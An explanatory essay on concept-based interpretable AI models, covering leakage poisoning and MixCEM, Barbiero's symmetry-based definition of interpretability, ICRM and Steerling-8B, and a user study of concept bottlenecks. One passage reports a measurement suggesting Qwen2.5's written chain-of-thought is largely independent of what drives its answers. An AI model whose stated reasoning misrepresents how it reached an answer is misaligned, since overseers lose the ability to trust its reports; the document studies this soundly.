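An expert might correct a model because an image is poor, such as a noisy X-ray that a doctor can still read. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici et al., 2025) reports that corrections to CEMs and similar models often fail on such images. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga led the paper, which appeared at ICML with Barbiero as third author.

When a person corrects "crested" in a CBM, the score becomes 1 whatever the photograph looks like. After enough corrections, the model is as accurate on noisy photographs as on clear ones. In a CEM, the correction selects the vector c⁺, which the model has computed from the photograph. In the earlier example of the cardinal behind a leaf, c⁺ was (2, 1), and the correction raised the probability to 88%. If noise in the photograph changes c⁺ to (0.3, 0.1), the same correction gives only 35%, so the model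 still gets the answer wrong even though the person supplied the right concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning, because the extra information that raises a CEM's accuracy on familiar images harms its predictions on unfamiliar ones.

Their repair, MixCEM, splits each vector into a fixed part, which is the same for every photograph, and a residual r, which depends on the photograph x:

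$$c^{\pm} = \bar{c}^{\,\pm} + (1 - H(p))\, r^{\pm}(x)$$

Here p is the model's probability that the concept is present, before any correction, and H(p) measures the model's uncertainty. H(p) is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and 1 when p is 0.5. The less certain the model is about a concept, the less of the residual it uses.

Suppose the fixed vector for "crested" is (1.5, 0.8) and noise produces a residual of (−1.2, −0.7). Adding the whole residual gives (0.3, 0.1), which leaves the probability of "cardinal" at the same useless 35%. But if the noise has left the model's prediction for the crest at 50%, H is 1 and the residual disappears. A correction then gives (1.5, 0.8), and the probability of "cardinal" rises to 79%. On a clear photograph where p is 0.9, the model would use about half of the residual. Training also drops residuals at random and penalises mistakes that the model makes with the fixed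 vectors alone, so that those vectors hold as much of the information needed for the answer as possible.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added speckled noise to test images from six tasks and corrected randomly chosen concepts. They compared each model with a baseline classifier that sees only the corrected concepts. A model that also sees the image should do at least as well, so a lower score suggests that the image is reducing its accuracy. Among the models designed to cope with missing concepts, only MixCEM usually stayed near or above the baseline. The exceptions were CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday images, and a short stretch of the CelebA test. The largest gains came on animal photographs with 90% of the concepts removed, where MixCEM improved accuracy after corrections by up to about 48% over CEM and 41% over IntCEM, a CEM variant trained to respond to corrections.

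On clean images, MixCEM's accuracy was at most about two percentage points below that of the best concept-based model. MixCEM helped much less on noisy images when nobody corrected its concept predictions. On the CUB bird photographs, with only a quarter of the concepts, MixCEM and CEM both scored between 74% and 75% on clean images. With 5% noise, MixCEM fell to 30% and CEM to 24%.

After corrections, MixCEM's accuracy on noisy images doesn't always return to its level on clean images, and the method can't help much if the noise is so bad that the expert can't recognise the concept. The method also relies on the model having low confidence on unfamiliar images. If the model has high confidence about a concept in a distorted photograph, MixCEM keeps most of the residual, and the poisoning can return.

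### Who labels the concepts

Each photograph in CUB needs labels for 112 concepts, and few other datasets have anything comparable. Researchers often have AI models supply the labels instead. A language model lists concepts relevant to the task, and a filter removes those that are too long, too similar to one another or absent from the data. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which compares images with text, then scores how well each image matches each concept's name. De Felice and colleagues used this method on chest X-rays labelled only for a collapsed lung. Their model reached 80.5% accuracy, against 80.0% for an ordinary network, but that doesn't show that its concepts mean what their names suggest.

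*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) examines whether large pretrained models can replace people as the source of concept labels. The leakage-poisoning experiments offer some evidence against relying on such models uncritically. On CIFAR-10, where the 143 concepts had machine-generated labels, the tested models scored between 67 and 74 on a measure of how well they separate images with a concept from those without it. On the full set of animal photographs, which came with concept labels, they scored between 84 and 95. The tasks differ in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blame label errors for MixCEM's weak results on CIFAR-10. They give the same explanation for CelebA, where people had made subjective judgements about faces, so human labels are imperfect too.

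*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) treats the supply of labels as a minor obstacle, since vision-language models can provide them, and focuses on letting people check what a model has learned from the labels. Its models compare each part of an image with learned prototypes, typical examples that people can view as pictures. The model selects the prototype that looks most similar and bases its concept predictions on it. A "Concept Alignment Table" shows every prototype's picture beside the concepts the model attaches to it.

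Suppose the table shows a picture of a leaf beside the concept "crested". A reader can see that the model has confused the two, which a score of 0.9 for "crested" would not reveal. The model makes the same mistake on every image it matches to that prototype, so correcting the entry once would correct all of them, whereas an ordinary concept intervention corrects one image at a time. This approach needs images divided into parts, which takes additional work, but it serves the paper's main aim of making the model's concepts match the meanings people give them.

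## What does he say makes an AI system interpretable, and does the evidence support him?

Barbiero argues that a model is interpretable to a particular person when its concepts mean what that person takes them to mean, its output depends only on those concepts, and it combines them in a way the person can follow. He and his co-authors also claim that a model can meet these conditions without losing accuracy. Their experiments support only the weaker claim that people can steer an accurate model through its concepts, because the accurate models they built also use information from outside the concepts.

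### From trust to a definition

During his doctorate, Barbiero told Eddington that many AI models are accurate but not interpretable, and therefore "not yet worthy of human trust". He added that such models raise legal and ethical concerns, but he didn't explain how to tell whether a model is interpretable.

His later theory papers try to answer that question. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, from early 2025, builds on the idea that a person should be able to reproduce a model's inferences. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, released that August, Barbiero and colleagues objected that existing definitions don't help people design interpretable models. They proposed a general definition meant to cover the informal ones and show what an interpretable design needs.

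Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, restated the definition as four symmetries. Under the first, a person can predict the model's answer if two routes always lead to the same result. For example, a birdwatcher can translate a photograph into "red, crested" and predict the species from that description, or the model can predict the species from the photograph and the birdwatcher can translate its answer.

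Nobody can check this for every possible input. Even at 10 by 10 pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images, or about 10³⁰. The other three symmetries make the check manageable. The model should keep only the information that matters for the answer. Its concepts should keep their meaning in translation, as "black" does when it becomes "noir" but not when it becomes "un". Its reasoning should also belong to a family of functions that the person can work with. A model that computes XOR is therefore interpretable to a researcher who knows a wide enough family of functions, but not to a student who understands only weighted sums.

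The machine learning researcher Kevin Murphy wrote in 2023 that interpretability will never have a universal mathematical definition. Barbiero and colleagues reply that it can have one if the definition includes the user as a variable. In the abstract, they also present their framework as a way to verify compliance with safety standards and regulations, but they don't apply it to any particular standard or law in the main text.

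*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that the four symmetries describe desirable properties without showing how violating them makes existing methods fail. The next paper partly met this objection by measuring violations in existing models.

### Three premises, three penalties

*The Standard Interpretable Model*, released in June 2026 and revised that November, adds a procedure for turning a definition into a working model. Barbiero and colleagues start from premises about what a user needs, express each premise as a symmetry, and turn each symmetry into something they can measure. They assume a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time to think. Different premises would produce a different theory, just as postulates other than Euclid's produce other geometries.

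Consider again a model that identifies northern cardinals from the concepts "red" and "crested", and a birdwatcher who can follow weighted sums.

The first premise is that the birdwatcher and the model agree on what the concepts mean. If the birdwatcher judges one bird redder than another, the model must give it a higher score for "red". Only the order counts, because people may use different scales. One way to get this agreement is to penalise the model during training for every pair it ranks the wrong way round. The other is to build the agreement into the architecture. For each pair the birdwatcher has ranked, the designer subtracts the model's internal representation of one bird from that of the other, then computes a single direction along which redness rises in all the pairs. The proof that this works covers only the ranked pairs, and Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that doing it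 efficiently on a large scale is an unsolved problem.

In a small artificial test, a network trained to match human scores had the lowest average error but put some pairs in the wrong order. A network with the constraint built in matched the scores less closely but misordered pairs least often. Low error is therefore weak evidence that a concept has kept its meaning.

According to the second premise, the output depends only on the concepts. Replacing the snow behind a cardinal with leaves changes neither its redness nor its crest, so it must not change the answer. To measure violations, the researchers use gradients, which describe how strongly a quantity responds to small changes in each part of the input:

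$$V = 1 - \frac{\lVert Q_c^{\top} Q_f \rVert_F^2}{\operatorname{rank}(\nabla_z f)}$$

The columns of Q_c are perpendicular unit vectors that span the input directions that affect the concepts, and Q_f does the same for the output f. V is 0 if the output responds only in directions that also affect the concepts, and 1 if it responds only in directions perpendicular to those. Suppose the input consists of three numbers, for redness, crest and background, and the output responds to them with strengths 2, 3 and 6. The squares for redness and crest, which affect the concepts, add up to 13 out of a total of 49, so V is 1 − 13/49, or about 0.73. If the output stops responding to the background, V falls to 0. A designer can add V to the training penalty, or guarantee that V is 0 by using a concept bottleneck.

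The third premise limits the reasoning to what the user can follow, which for this birdwatcher means weighted sums. To test a rule, raise the original crest score by some amount, then separately lower it by the same amount. The average of the two results must equal the original result. The rule 2 × red + 3 × crested − 3 passes this test, but a rule containing the square of "crested" fails. The training penalty discourages curvature, while the architectural solution uses a last layer that can compute only weighted sums.

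That last test doesn't limit the length of the sum, so a weighted sum of a thousand concepts would pass. Yet Barbiero and colleagues write that no human can make sense of a rule with a thousand conditions. To make a system interpretable to a human user, the designer would also have to limit the number of concepts.

Penalising a model for violating a premise gives a weaker guarantee than building the premise into its architecture. When the researchers penalised violations of the second premise at a single point, the output came to depend on the concept near that point but not elsewhere.

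### What the measurements found in existing models

Barbiero and colleagues tinted copies of a handwritten digit increasingly strong shades of red, then used them to test CLIP, Moondream2 and Qwen2, three vision-language models that researchers use to label concepts. They used CLIP to compare each image with the word "red". They showed the other two models pairs of images, asked which was redder, and took the majority of three answers.

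All three models departed substantially from the true order. Moondream2 and Qwen2 could also change their answers when the researchers swapped the two images. The researchers then repaired Moondream2, which had made the most errors, without retraining it. They sorted a set of reference images by redness, matched each test image to the reference image with the most similar internal representation, and recovered the exact order. The model's image encoder had therefore kept the information, and the errors probably arose when the model turned it into an answer. But the test covered only one colour on one kind of image, and the repair requires somebody to know the right order of the reference images, which is easy for redness but much harder for a concept such as "signs of early disease".

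The second experiment was on chain-of-thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before or alongside its answer. Barbiero and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5 to give answers with explanations and measured V, treating the explanation as the set of concepts. V was consistently above 0.8. They conclude that the information behind the answer is largely independent of the information in the explanation, which agrees with earlier findings that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. However, V measures responses to very small changes in the model's internal numbers. It doesn't measure the effect of replacing a sentence of the reasoning, so a high value doesn't prove that the text has no effect.

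The results were better for Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs and the largest concept-based model available. It has about 33,000 concepts learned from labels and another 101,000 learned without them. Barbiero and colleagues left out the unlabelled concepts and calculated how many labelled ones they needed to account for the model's next-word prediction. V fell below 0.1 with the 500 most active, about 1.5% of the labelled concepts.

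The researchers left out the unlabelled concepts, so this result doesn't show how much the complete model relies on them. They also point out that 500 concepts are too many for a person to inspect. When they switched off all but 16, V fell to almost zero, but the model's predictions got worse.

Barbiero returned to Steerling in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (August 2026). He adapted a notation from physics in which a circle represents an array of numbers and each line from it represents one dimension. Joining two lines means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. He used this notation to draw Steerling's main components, then translated the drawing into 33 lines of code. The drawing also makes Steerling's residual, a path to the output that bypasses the labelled concepts, easy to see.

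### Is the trade-off an artefact?

In the abstract of *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues call the accuracy-interpretability trade-off "an artefact of model design". They report that their language models match ordinary ones "without making any compromise on interpretability".

Their own mathematics limits this claim, because concepts usually carry less information about the answer than the input does. Avoiding the trade-off therefore requires either better concepts or a residual.

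They chose a residual with two restrictions. In the simplest version, the model adds two parts:

$$f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z)$$

F, the interpretable part, uses only the concepts c, while the residual r uses the whole input z. The first restriction, isolation, means that F learns as if r did not exist, and r learns to correct F's errors. This prevents r from learning what F could predict from the concepts. The second, consistency, means that correcting a concept changes the full model's output by as much as it changes F's.

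Suppose F scores the cardinal behind a leaf at −0.6, and the residual adds 1.5. The total is 0.9, or a probability of 71%. When the birdwatcher corrects "crested" from 0.2 to 1, F's score rises by 2.4, to 1.8. The total also rises by 2.4, to 3.3, or 96%. The birdwatcher knows exactly what the correction did but still can't tell whether the 1.5 came from the shape of the beak, the snow in the background, or something else.

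The researchers compared this design, called ICRM, with three other concept-based language models and an ordinary one. They trained all five from scratch on text based on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 2,000 word pieces. Software extracted the 623 concepts. The main measure was perplexity, for which lower is better. It is roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave a model as uncertain as it is about the next word piece.

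| Model | Residual | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | None | More than 10 times the ordinary model's | Strongest |
| CRM | Unrestricted | Within a small factor of the ordinary model's | About a third of the bottleneck's |
| Steerling-like | Trained to avoid concept information | Within a small factor of the ordinary model's | Weakest |
| ICRM | Isolated, trained for consistency | Lowest of the four | About twice CRM's |

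The Steerling-like model's figures aren't fully comparable because the researchers had to change its concepts earlier in the computation. In a separate test of whether concepts could steer the text towards related words, this model showed the sharpest contrast between a concept switched on and one switched off.

ICRM improves on CRM. It predicts better, and changing a concept has the same effect whether the residual is on or off. Switching on a group of concepts more than doubled the probability of the related words, as it did in the plain bottleneck. Removing the residual also leaves the user with a working interpretable model.

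But that model's perplexity is in the same range as the plain bottleneck's, and more than ten times the ordinary model's. With the residual on, ICRM predicts well but no longer satisfies the second premise, because changes outside the concepts can affect the output. Barbiero and colleagues say ICRM satisfies that premise by construction, but this is true only of its concept part. Users have to choose between accuracy and a complete explanation by switching the residual on or off.

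The abstract's word "match" also overstates the results, in which the residual closes most, but not all, of the gap. The models are tiny, and they differ in size. The ordinary one has 4.2 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and ICRM has 6.0 million, so some of ICRM's accuracy may come from its extra size. Each ICRM prediction also passes through a weighted sum of up to 623 concepts, which few people could follow.

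The other way to avoid the trade-off is to use better concepts. Debot and Marra had already found that the trade-off can disappear in digit addition, where the digits alone determine the answer. For language, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that capability and interpretability both improved as the company increased its training compute a thousandfold. This is a more direct test at scale than the one with the TinyStories models, though it comes from the company that makes Steerling.

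Barbiero's earlier work does poorly under the new theory. A table comparing several dozen methods includes the Concept Embedding Model, which he and his co-authors presented in 2022 as going beyond the trade-off. The model fails the second and third premises, has no isolation, and is only encouraged in training to satisfy the first premise. ICRM addresses every column, and its architecture guarantees isolation, which Steerling only encourages in training. However, the columns come from the theory that ICRM's designers used to build it.

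### The dispute with mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network computes its answers by looking for readable features in its internal numbers and tracing the circuits that connect them. Barbiero and colleagues object that finding a feature in a network doesn't mean the network's output has to depend on it. The network can still compute its output from anything else it contains, so a circuit describes only part of the computation. Forcing predictions through the extracted features lowers accuracy, and attempts to steer a model with them have had limited success.

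They also object to the effort it takes to work out what the features mean. A new version of the model may contain entirely different features, so the work has to start again with every release.

One argument for mechanistic interpretability is that it can be used to examine the models people already use. Almost none of these models has a concept bottleneck, and building a different kind of model doesn't help anyone examine them. Barbiero's repair of Moondream2 relied on the same sort of work, since he and his co-authors found usable information about redness inside a finished network that nobody had designed to be interpretable.

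Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, and his colleagues defended a "pragmatic" approach in 2025. As Barbiero and colleagues summarize it, Nanda's group would choose methods by how well they solve problems on the way to safe artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities). By that standard, a method that exposes a dangerous fault is useful even if it satisfies none of the symmetries. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), a position paper by Hadas Orgad and colleagues, similarly proposes judging interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. Barbiero and colleagues also want practical results but reply that neither group explains how to design a model that delivers them.

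*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* also warns of a "streetlight effect", the tendency to search only where looking is easiest. Researchers who accept only structure that fits human concepts may miss other structure that affects what a model does. The TinyStories results partly support this objection. The 623 concepts alone predicted the text very poorly, so much of what the accurate models had learned was in the residual, and the three premises offer no way to interpret it.

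### Do concepts help people decide?

Barbiero and colleagues argue that mathematics or measurement can determine whether a model satisfies a given symmetry, so no user study is needed. They accept that user studies can test other claims, such as the claim that a person can predict the model's behaviour or correct it successfully.

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested how well people make decisions with ordinary concept bottleneck models. Barbiero is not an author, but four of the six authors have written other papers with him. Each of the 705 participants classified ten items, which were either emails (legitimate or fraudulent) or photographs of sparrows (one of two species). The models used six concepts and classified eight of the ten items correctly. Some participants had no help, some saw only the model's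 answer, some saw the answer and the concepts, and some could also change the concepts and see the answer update.

| Participants' accuracy (%) | No help | Answer only | Concepts shown | Concepts editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| Sparrows | 73 | 79 | 82 | 83 |

With the emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy by similar amounts. But when the model was wrong, participants who saw concepts they couldn't edit classified 68% of the emails correctly, compared with 55% for participants who saw only the answer. With the sparrows, participants who saw concepts did significantly better than those without help, but not significantly better than those who saw only the answer.

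About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, accuracy on the sparrows rose to 86%, just high enough to be a statistically significant improvement over people who saw only the answer. The people who edited concepts may have been more careful, but the researchers doubt that this explains the whole gain, because the same exclusion made no difference with the emails. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the researchers had chosen sparrow photographs in which every concept was clearly visible and had checked the labels by hand.

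Participants mostly used the corrections as intended. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right.

Showing the concepts did not raise people's overall trust in the model. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who edited concepts were slightly less inclined to agree that the model could outperform a novice. Barbiero's remark to Eddington was about whether a model deserves trust, and people who have just corrected its mistakes may have good reason to trust it less.
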